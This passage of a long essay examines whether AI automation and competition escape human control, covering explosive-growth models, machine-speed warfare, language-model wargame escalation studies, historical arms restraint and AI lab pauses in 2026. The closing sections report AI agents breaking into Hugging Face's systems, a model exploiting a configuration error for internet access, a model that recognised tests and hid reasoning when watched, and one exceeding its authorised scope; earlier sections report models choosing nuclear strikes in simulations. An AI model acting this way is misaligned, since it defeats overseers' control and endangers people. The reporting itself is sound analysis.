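Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model breaks down, but only after extraordinary growth.

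In the slower simulation, the next 75 years look almost the same whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of tasks for ever. After that, capital's share of income goes to 100% if machines take over every task, but to zero if people keep 3%, because their work is then the only thing in short supply and earns nearly all income.

The results are preliminary, and one of their main inputs is shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halved the resulting rates of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

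In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth could accelerate far sooner. Their model includes feedback between several kinds of research and the extra research funding that higher output provides. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years once AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects a longer wait, because the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly machines would take over the remaining tasks, which we can't determine from history.

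In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and looked for early signs of one in economic statistics. Productivity growth should speed up beforehand, but it averaged only 1% a year from 2000 to 2014, well below its peak in the 1950s. Capital should also grow faster than output, but it wasn't doing so. Capital's share of income was rising, as was the share of computers, software and similar assets in the capital stock. But if those two trends continued, a singularity was still about a century away.

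His data stop before the present generation of AI, so they can't be evidence against it. Extending a trend is also a poor way to detect a process that accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a related point using a measure from epidemiology, the number of new infections each patient causes. The equivalent number for AI improvements can pass one, so that progress amplifies itself, before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be fast without amplifying itself, for instance because companies keep spending more.

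### Where things stand

The American economy still depends heavily on people. Household spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, labour received 65% of income in 1950, 67% in 1975 and 2000, and 58% in 2023. The recent fall is large, but nearly all of it came before firms had generative AI. In Nordhaus's simulation, rapid growth became obvious once capital's share of income passed 80%. If capital's share in the United States kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80% in about 2120.

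The same figures show that a lot of automation can happen without displacing labour's income. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

Firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. US Census Bureau figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026, show the share of firms using it rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

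Software has changed most, and its bottlenecks are easy to see. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described by MIT Sloan, September 2026). People still had to decide what was worth releasing, and users had no more time to try new software.

AI research has moved fastest toward automation, according to the companies that do it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so outsiders can't take the figure at face value. Even if the 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But the share rose by about 25 percentage points in six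 months, so it could be very different a year later.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI now improves AI strongly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. They follow one trip around the loop:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. An improvement by a factor of about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI.
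2. More capable AI makes research more productive, by an amount that nobody has measured well.
3. More productive research finds better algorithms. In recent years research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they treat this step as one for one.

The loop can sustain acceleration only if each point on the index makes research about 15% more productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening.

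They call the calculation rough, and it could be wrong in either direction. The engineers very probably overstated their gains, but averaging over more than a year hides any recent increase. In a note on the work, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and employs two of the work's authors, says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation tests whether AI research reinforces itself. A loop that passed the threshold could still need human researchers, because the test holds their number constant rather than removing them.

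### Robots, chips and power

Software alone can't mine copper or replace a worn bearing, so an economy without people would also need robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how human-level AI would control dexterous robots that extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build factories, power plants and chips. The industrial base could then double repeatedly without running short of labour. Before the robots were ready, AI might speed up the change by designing them and managing the people who build them.

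Parts of such a loop have existed for years. The Japanese company Fanuc has a factory where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days without supervision. But people elsewhere mine the ore, run the power stations and buy the finished robots. Machines are further from making the most advanced chips on their own. Chipmakers need equipment that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers. An economy of machines would have to reproduce that whole network, since one missing part would stop the rest.

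Pueyo doubts that machines will always be cheaper than human workers. People are made of common elements that nature recycles, while electronics need scarce minerals that take a lot of energy to recover once they are scattered. He thinks that if those minerals ran short, firms might keep human workers for some jobs, though probably at very low wages.

Energy sets a firmer limit. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew with output at 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, it would equal all that sunlight in 29 years, and waste heat would be disastrous well before then. At 3% a year, it would take nearly three centuries. Greater efficiency would postpone the limit, but an economy on one planet can't grow at 35% a year for long.

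For now, the loop also needs people's permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What to measure

The most direct measure of how close an economy is to running without people would be the number of human hours needed to build one more robot, including those of miners, electricians and truck drivers as well as factory staff. If a robot takes 1,000 hours and people can supply 100 million hours a year, the economy can build at most 100,000 robots a year. Cutting the figure to 10 hours raises the limit to 10 million, but labour stops being a limit only when the figure reaches zero. Statisticians could estimate the hours per robot from the tables they already compile of what each industry buys from the others.

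The same tables could show who the final customers are. Most machinery that firms sell each other today ultimately helps make products for households or governments. If a growing group of firms made products that never reached either, even indirectly, that would be the first real evidence of Krašovec's economy without consumers.

Pay is a less reliable guide because, in Edhan and Hellman's model, total income from work can shrink as jobs disappear while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. The change would show up in statistics on total labour income, and in a comparison between what owners save and what further automation costs. Spending on automated tasks would also be useful to track. If it started to rise as those tasks got cheaper, instead of continuing to fall, weak links would slow growth less than Jones and Tonetti suppose.

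The best evidence on AI research would come from experiments in which a company gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of human help, AI help and computing power, to see which of these limited their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff or twice the computing power. They also want laboratories to publish how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on the share spent on running models.

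## Does machine speed take war out of human hands?

Since about 1980, navies have had guns that can fire without a person approving each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx uses its own radar to find incoming missiles, then aims and shoots while its crew watches and can switch it off. A missile detected 15 kilometres from the ship would arrive in 50 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in about 17 seconds at 900 metres a second. An officer who needs 20 seconds to read the radar picture and approve the shot could respond in time to the slower missile but not the faster one.

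Few people object to automating that decision. Those who think war is escaping human control expect the same pressure to lead militaries to automate higher-level decisions too, from firing a gun up to those made by the general staff.

### From drill to machines

In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), the philosopher Manuel DeLanda argued that armies have long tried to take judgement away from the people who do the fighting. Around 1600, for example, the Dutch commander Maurice of Nassau had soldiers practise loading and firing a musket as more than forty separate movements, so that they could do it under fire without thinking. Once computers could follow such routines, armies had less need for soldiers trained to follow them. DeLanda expected the next step to be "predatory" machines that hunt people without human control.

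DeLanda imagines how a robot historian would tell this story. Techgnosis' *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes a passage from his book in which the robot sees people as "industrious insects pollinating an independent species of machine-flowers". Competition between armies selects the machines, as usefulness to people did in Butler's letter. But DeLanda also suggested ways to keep people in the loop, such as better interfaces with machines, so he can't have thought the outcome was settled.

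Faster warfare has sometimes given people more to decide. In the nineteenth century, rifles made close formations suicidal, and the Prussian army trained junior officers to pursue the commander's aim as they judged best, because orders from the rear arrived too late. Speed shifts decisions to whoever is closest to the fighting, and until recently that was always a person.

### Flash war

Opposing militaries' machines might escalate a conflict before anyone could step in. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, calls this danger a "flash war". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compared it to stock trading, where people can't intervene within milliseconds. If the side that reacts faster wins more engagements, its rival has a reason to shorten or drop human review. Nobody has tested how the two sides' machines respond to each other, because each side keeps its software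 secret. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, has asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

Suppose each reply is 10% stronger than the attack it answers. If the two sides reply once a day, the fighting nearly doubles in intensity in a week, and diplomats have had a week to talk. If machines reply once a second, it nearly doubles in seven seconds and grows 300-fold in a minute. But if each reply is 10% weaker than the last, the exchange dies out, as in Richardson's stable case, and does so sooner with machines. Speed takes away the time people need to notice that the reactions are too strong and change them.

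Machines also run out of ammunition, and missiles and drones take time to reach their targets. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, says Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed and doesn't depend on physical logistics.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" on the American stock market shows how such an escalation can happen and how it can stop. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. As buyers grew scarce, high-speed traders quickly traded the contracts among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

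Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' findings on what followed. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. Sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings had sold over 80,000 contracts in all, while buyers who wanted to keep the contracts had bought only about 50,000. The price fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

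The pause worked because buyers came back, even though, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51. But a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares at about 2:45. Some shares traded for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law estimates that the crash wiped out about $1 trillion at its worst. Prices recovered most of that the same afternoon.

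In June the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US market had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

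At 2:45:28 a machine stopped the other machines, following a rule that people had written beforehand. People can therefore control a process too fast for them to follow, if they decide in advance when it must stop. But the rule worked because one exchange ran the market in E-Minis and every trader had to obey it. Scharre pointed out in an article summarised by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works, that battlefields have no such fail-safes. No third party can halt both armies at once, and an army that pauses alone for five seconds lets its enemy fire unopposed. Nor can anyone undo the sinking of a ship afterwards, as an exchange can cancel a trade.

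Each side can still put limits on its own machines. The fund manager could have told his program to stop selling below a certain price, and a commander can restrict drones to one valley, ten shots or two hours. Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and favours circuit breakers like these. A side can adopt them without the enemy's consent, but it may lose some engagements as a result, and the enemy can't easily verify that the limits exist.

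### Petrov and Perimeter

Scharre's *Army of None* begins with the night of 26 September 1983. AI and Faith's review of the book recounts that the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, and that its forces were on high alert for American retaliation. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the new satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the satellites.

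Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he drew on knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, since a first strike makes sense only if it destroys most of the enemy's weapons. He also had minutes to think, because missiles take about half an hour to fly between the two countries. If the Soviet Union had connected the satellites directly to its missiles, neither his judgement nor the half-hour would have helped.

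Around 1985, the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system Western writers nicknamed the "Dead Hand". According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the general staff was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles. The designers had considered leaving out the crew but decided against it.

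Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, argued that Perimeter, often cited as the ultimate loss of control, gave leaders more time. If they were sure they could retaliate even after their own deaths, they didn't have to fire at the first warning. His argument depends on the sensors working and on the crew's judgement, and nobody has tested either in a nuclear war. Automation can also appeal to governments for a reason other than speed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats can be more believable when automated systems back them, because people then have less control.

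### Language models in a crisis

Armed forces have begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to suggest plans. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, all now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated at first and tended to build up their countries' armed forces.

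GPT-3.5 escalated most on average. In the scenario that began without a conflict, its severity score rose from about 10 to 26, an increase of 156%, which the paper gives as 256%. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training, which ended one of its explanations with "We have it! Let's use it," used them in about 7%.

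Simple adjustments can reduce this behaviour a great deal. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. The model still became more aggressive over the fourteen days.

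Payne's experiment produced far more nuclear use. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, the players chose their moves without seeing each other's. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

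GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline, because it became much more willing to escalate when it was about to lose. If machine-speed fighting puts every decision under a deadline, a model that seems restrained in unhurried tests may not stay restrained. But Payne used different scenarios for the open-ended games and the games with deadlines, so he can't be sure that the deadlines alone caused the change.

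The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. The player who chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game regardless of how many people survived.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered separate multiple-choice questions instead of playing a game. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, all eight chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

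Repetition explains part of the difference. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would include it, about half of Payne's 95%. The rules of his game probably account for much of the rest.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model might give the opposite answer if asked again.

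People escalate in such exercises too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities in the same simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that some of the escalation comes from the exercises themselves. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round but only 16% to 33% in the second, so good agreement at the start of a crisis is a poor guide to what a model will recommend later.

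None of these experiments included a commander who could overrule the models. They are evidence about the quality of a model's advice, but they don't show how much power over decisions an army would give it.

### Software for commanders

The sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 people who work on military technology in the United States, Britain and Israel for *AI, Automation, and War*. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* reports his conclusion that hopes and fears of full autonomy are misplaced. Armed forces use AI mainly to understand what is happening, plan operations and find targets, and commanders remain in charge. King also rejects the popular idea that people and machines are members of one team, because it treats a tool as an equal. He thinks the important change is how closely armed forces now work with technology companies.

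King's interviews are good evidence of how these organisations intend to work, but insiders may be less reliable about how much thought goes into an approval, since they have reason to say that people remain in charge. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* about software that had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The army replied that analysts had to check targets independently. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, making every decision but with little time to find a reason to reject a target.

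In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay explains why AI may not replace commanders even if armies want it to. Commercial AI works well where there are plenty of data, many chances to practise and laws that keep business predictable. War is rare and confusing, and the enemy tries to make past experience useless. Automation also creates work, because easier analysis raises the demand for people who can collect data, repair software and decide what to look for.

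Lindsay revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on "Star Wars", President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that the system's software would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against decoys whose characteristics nobody knew. He noted that the armed forces made other software reliable by fixing it in the field, sometimes flying programmers to ships by helicopter, but that a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

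This argument is much stronger for some decisions than for others. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video, which is plenty for teaching software to recognise a tank. There are too few nuclear crises on record for software to learn when to back down, but a government could still buy a system that it wrongly believes will work.

### What people still decide

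The time available differs greatly from one military decision to another, and so does the part that machines play.

| Decision | Time available | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile near a ship | Seconds | Can act alone |
| Choose a target for an air strike | Minutes to days | Suggest targets for people to approve |
| Respond to a warning of nuclear attack | Less than half an hour | Detect and report |
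| Start, widen or end a war | Usually days or longer | Supply intelligence and advice |

In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged autonomy more than the need for speed has. Pilots who steer small drones by radio often lose them near the target because the enemy jams the signal. Both sides have so far fitted some drones with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the drone the rest of the way. A few older weapons select targets without a human. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one it finds.

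The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks proceed by consensus, so one government can block a treaty.

An automated shot can start a crisis without determining how it ends. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan Island. The collision took seconds and killed the Chinese pilot, but the two governments negotiated for eleven days and settled it peacefully. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying it would have killed about 150 people when Iran had destroyed only a machine. In both cases, governments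 had time to reconsider because they had not committed their forces to an automatic reply.

A warning of nuclear attack leaves far less time. After officers have checked the warning and explained the options, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But software can influence such a decision by shaping the evidence and options that reach the president, who can't check much of either in ten minutes. Governments that keep weapons able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, can wait to find out whether a warning is true before they respond.

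Machines may have the least influence over how a war ends. A government that has lost a thousand drones can order a thousand more, so defeat on the battlefield won't necessarily make it give in. Scharre expects that people will still have to suffer and die before governments agree to stop.

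## Can people stop a process that competition rewards?

Governments have sometimes held back from a useful weapon or a profitable product without first losing a war. Some of these restraints lasted, while others ended when governments cheated secretly or withdrew openly.

Four conditions help explain the difference: what a party would gain by cheating, whether others could see it, how many parties have to hold back, and whether they can get what they want some other way. The first two mattered in the game with two rivals, where a penalty deterred cheating only if it outweighed the gain, and had to be larger if some cheating stayed hidden. A pause is easier to arrange than a permanent stop, since each party gives up only time.

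| Case | Who had to hold back | Could others see a breach? | Gain from a breach | Substitute | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan, from 1607 | One government and the lords under it | Yes | Small in peacetime | Swords and existing guns | About 250 years |
| Ozone-destroying gases, from 1987 | A few chemical firms, then every country | Yes, in the air | Small once substitutes were cheap | Other gases | Still holds |
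| Nuclear tests above ground, from 1963 | Three states at first | Yes | Moderate | Underground tests | Still holds |
| Much of the economy, spring 2020 | Each government separately | Yes | Small while customers stayed at home | Home working, state pay | Weeks or months |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | A few states with the means | Hardly | Uncertain, possibly large | Nuclear weapons, for some | One major state never stopped |
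| Battleships, from 1922 | Five navies | Mostly | Large | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | About 15 years |
| Bombing of cities, 1939 | The states at war | Yes | Large, or so they feared | None that seemed as good | Months at most |

### Restraint that lasted

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The American essayist Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then chose to return to the sword. The Tokugawa shogunate began restricting gunmaking in 1607, and Perrin thought the restrictions suited the samurai, who disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman.

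Tokugawa Japan stopped improving guns and fighting large battles with them, but it did not give them up. David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns throughout the period, mostly to protect their crops from boar and deer. The lords also kept gunners in their armies. Peace explains the change more simply than a love of swords does. After a rebellion that ended in 1638, the country had no major war for more than two centuries, so a lord had little to gain from better guns. The restraint lasted until Perry's warships arrived.

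The ozone treaty comes closest to a permanent stop. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed its members to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out to gain business could lose business instead. DuPont, the largest producer, had dropped its opposition to international limits by 1986, when it thought it could develop substitutes.

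Some producers cheated on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas the treaty had banned, had been rising for several years. Other researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The treaty survived because anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas, and because manufacturers that had built new plants for substitutes had little reason to go back. But nobody had to give up refrigerators, and the industry kept growing with different chemicals. Some of these turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, which governments then had to limit too.

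Efforts to restrain nuclear testing have produced both a pause that failed and a limit that lasted. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons. It must have prepared much of this test series while it was still observing the pause, so a pause can give a rival time to get ready to resume.

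In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign, but both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere, China last in 1980. Testing moved underground, where roughly 1,500 of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions have taken place. The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the world's stock of warheads peaked more than twenty years later.

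A broader treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Yet from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested. Seismometers make a secret test of any size risky. States with long experience of testing gave up least by stopping, because they can study their warheads with computers and old test data, and because a ban keeps newcomers from catching up. For them the end of testing may well be permanent, but testing was only one part of a rivalry that continues.

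### The spring of 2020

In 2020, governments and citizens frightened of Covid-19 interrupted economic growth more abruptly than any treaty has. China's National Bureau of Statistics reported that output in the first quarter was 6.8% lower than a year earlier. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics first estimated that output fell by 20.4% in April alone. India officially estimated that output from April to June was 23.9% lower than a year earlier. American output fell by about 9% in the second quarter, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported as an annual rate of 31.4%, the fall that would have resulted if that pace had lasted a year.

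These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that capital is already beyond human control. Governments closed profitable businesses within days and paid millions of people not to work because they thought something else mattered more. They didn't need an agreement to do this, although it helped that most were doing the same thing.

The shutdowns are weaker evidence about competition, because a restaurant that stayed open would have had few customers. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring American areas with different rules and found that visits to businesses fell by about 60 percentage points. Legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points, so most of the decline was voluntary. Governments also borrowed heavily to preserve firms and jobs, and by mid-2021 American output was above its pre-shutdown level. People showed that they could halt much of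 an economy for a few weeks, but almost nobody was trying to halt growth permanently.

### Restraint that failed or ran out

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons before any treaty required it, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, made the ban international but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

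Soviet biological weapons plants were hard to identify because a fermenter that can grow anthrax can also make vaccine. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The ban failed to stop the Soviet program, which continued under it for two decades. The United States stopped alone and was no worse off, largely because it had nuclear weapons and thought biological weapons added little.

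Battleships were much harder to hide. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped ships, stopped building new battleships for ten years with a few exceptions, and accepted limits on their total tonnage. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, and Japan 315,000. The countries then competed in cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number. Another treaty restricted cruisers further in 1930. Japan resented its lower limit, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit for a single battleship.

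The naval treaties saved the five governments that signed them a great deal of money for about fifteen years. They lasted as long as all five preferred the limits to an open race. When Japan no longer did, the others could see what it was doing but had no way to hold it to the limits.

Attempts to limit bombing before the Second World War failed. Jurists drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1922 and 1923, but governments did not adopt them. The disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 discussed abolishing bombers, but delegates worried that a country could turn airliners into bombers within days. When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked both sides not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month and Rotterdam the following May, and Britain began to bomb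 the Ruhr the day after Rotterdam. Everyone could see these breaches, but countries could punish them only by bombing in return.

Visibility helped in most of these cases, but it was not enough. Restraint lasted where the parties lost interest in what they had given up, as with CFCs, or where one authority had power over all the rivals, as in Japan. Seven well-known cases can't establish a general rule, and the conditions tend to occur together. For example, a party gains less by cheating on a weapons ban when the weapon has a good substitute. Historians also write more about famous treaties than about technologies that governments quietly left alone, so the record may make restraint look rarer than it is.

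### AI companies hit the brakes, briefly

AI development is a current test of the same conditions, and its outcome is still open. Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in 2025, when it wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

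In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a pause possible, but did not ask for a pause itself.

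In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release the model involved, GPT-6 Astra. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had found that Astra could recognise a test about half the time and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had said they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

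On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by AI's growing part in building the next AI. He proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would set common limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

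OpenAI paused again eight days later, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to an OpenAI statement carried by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

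The federal government did not want to slow anyone down, and President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the one-page document has no legal force and includes no penalties or supervising agency. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development. Texas paused approvals of data centres, but companies that can build in other states can avoid the pause.

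### What happened after October

Anthropic has made the longest delay so far. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Amodei, described the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also set out principles for a law. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He thinks voluntary rules are not enough, because one company that ignores them could endanger everybody.

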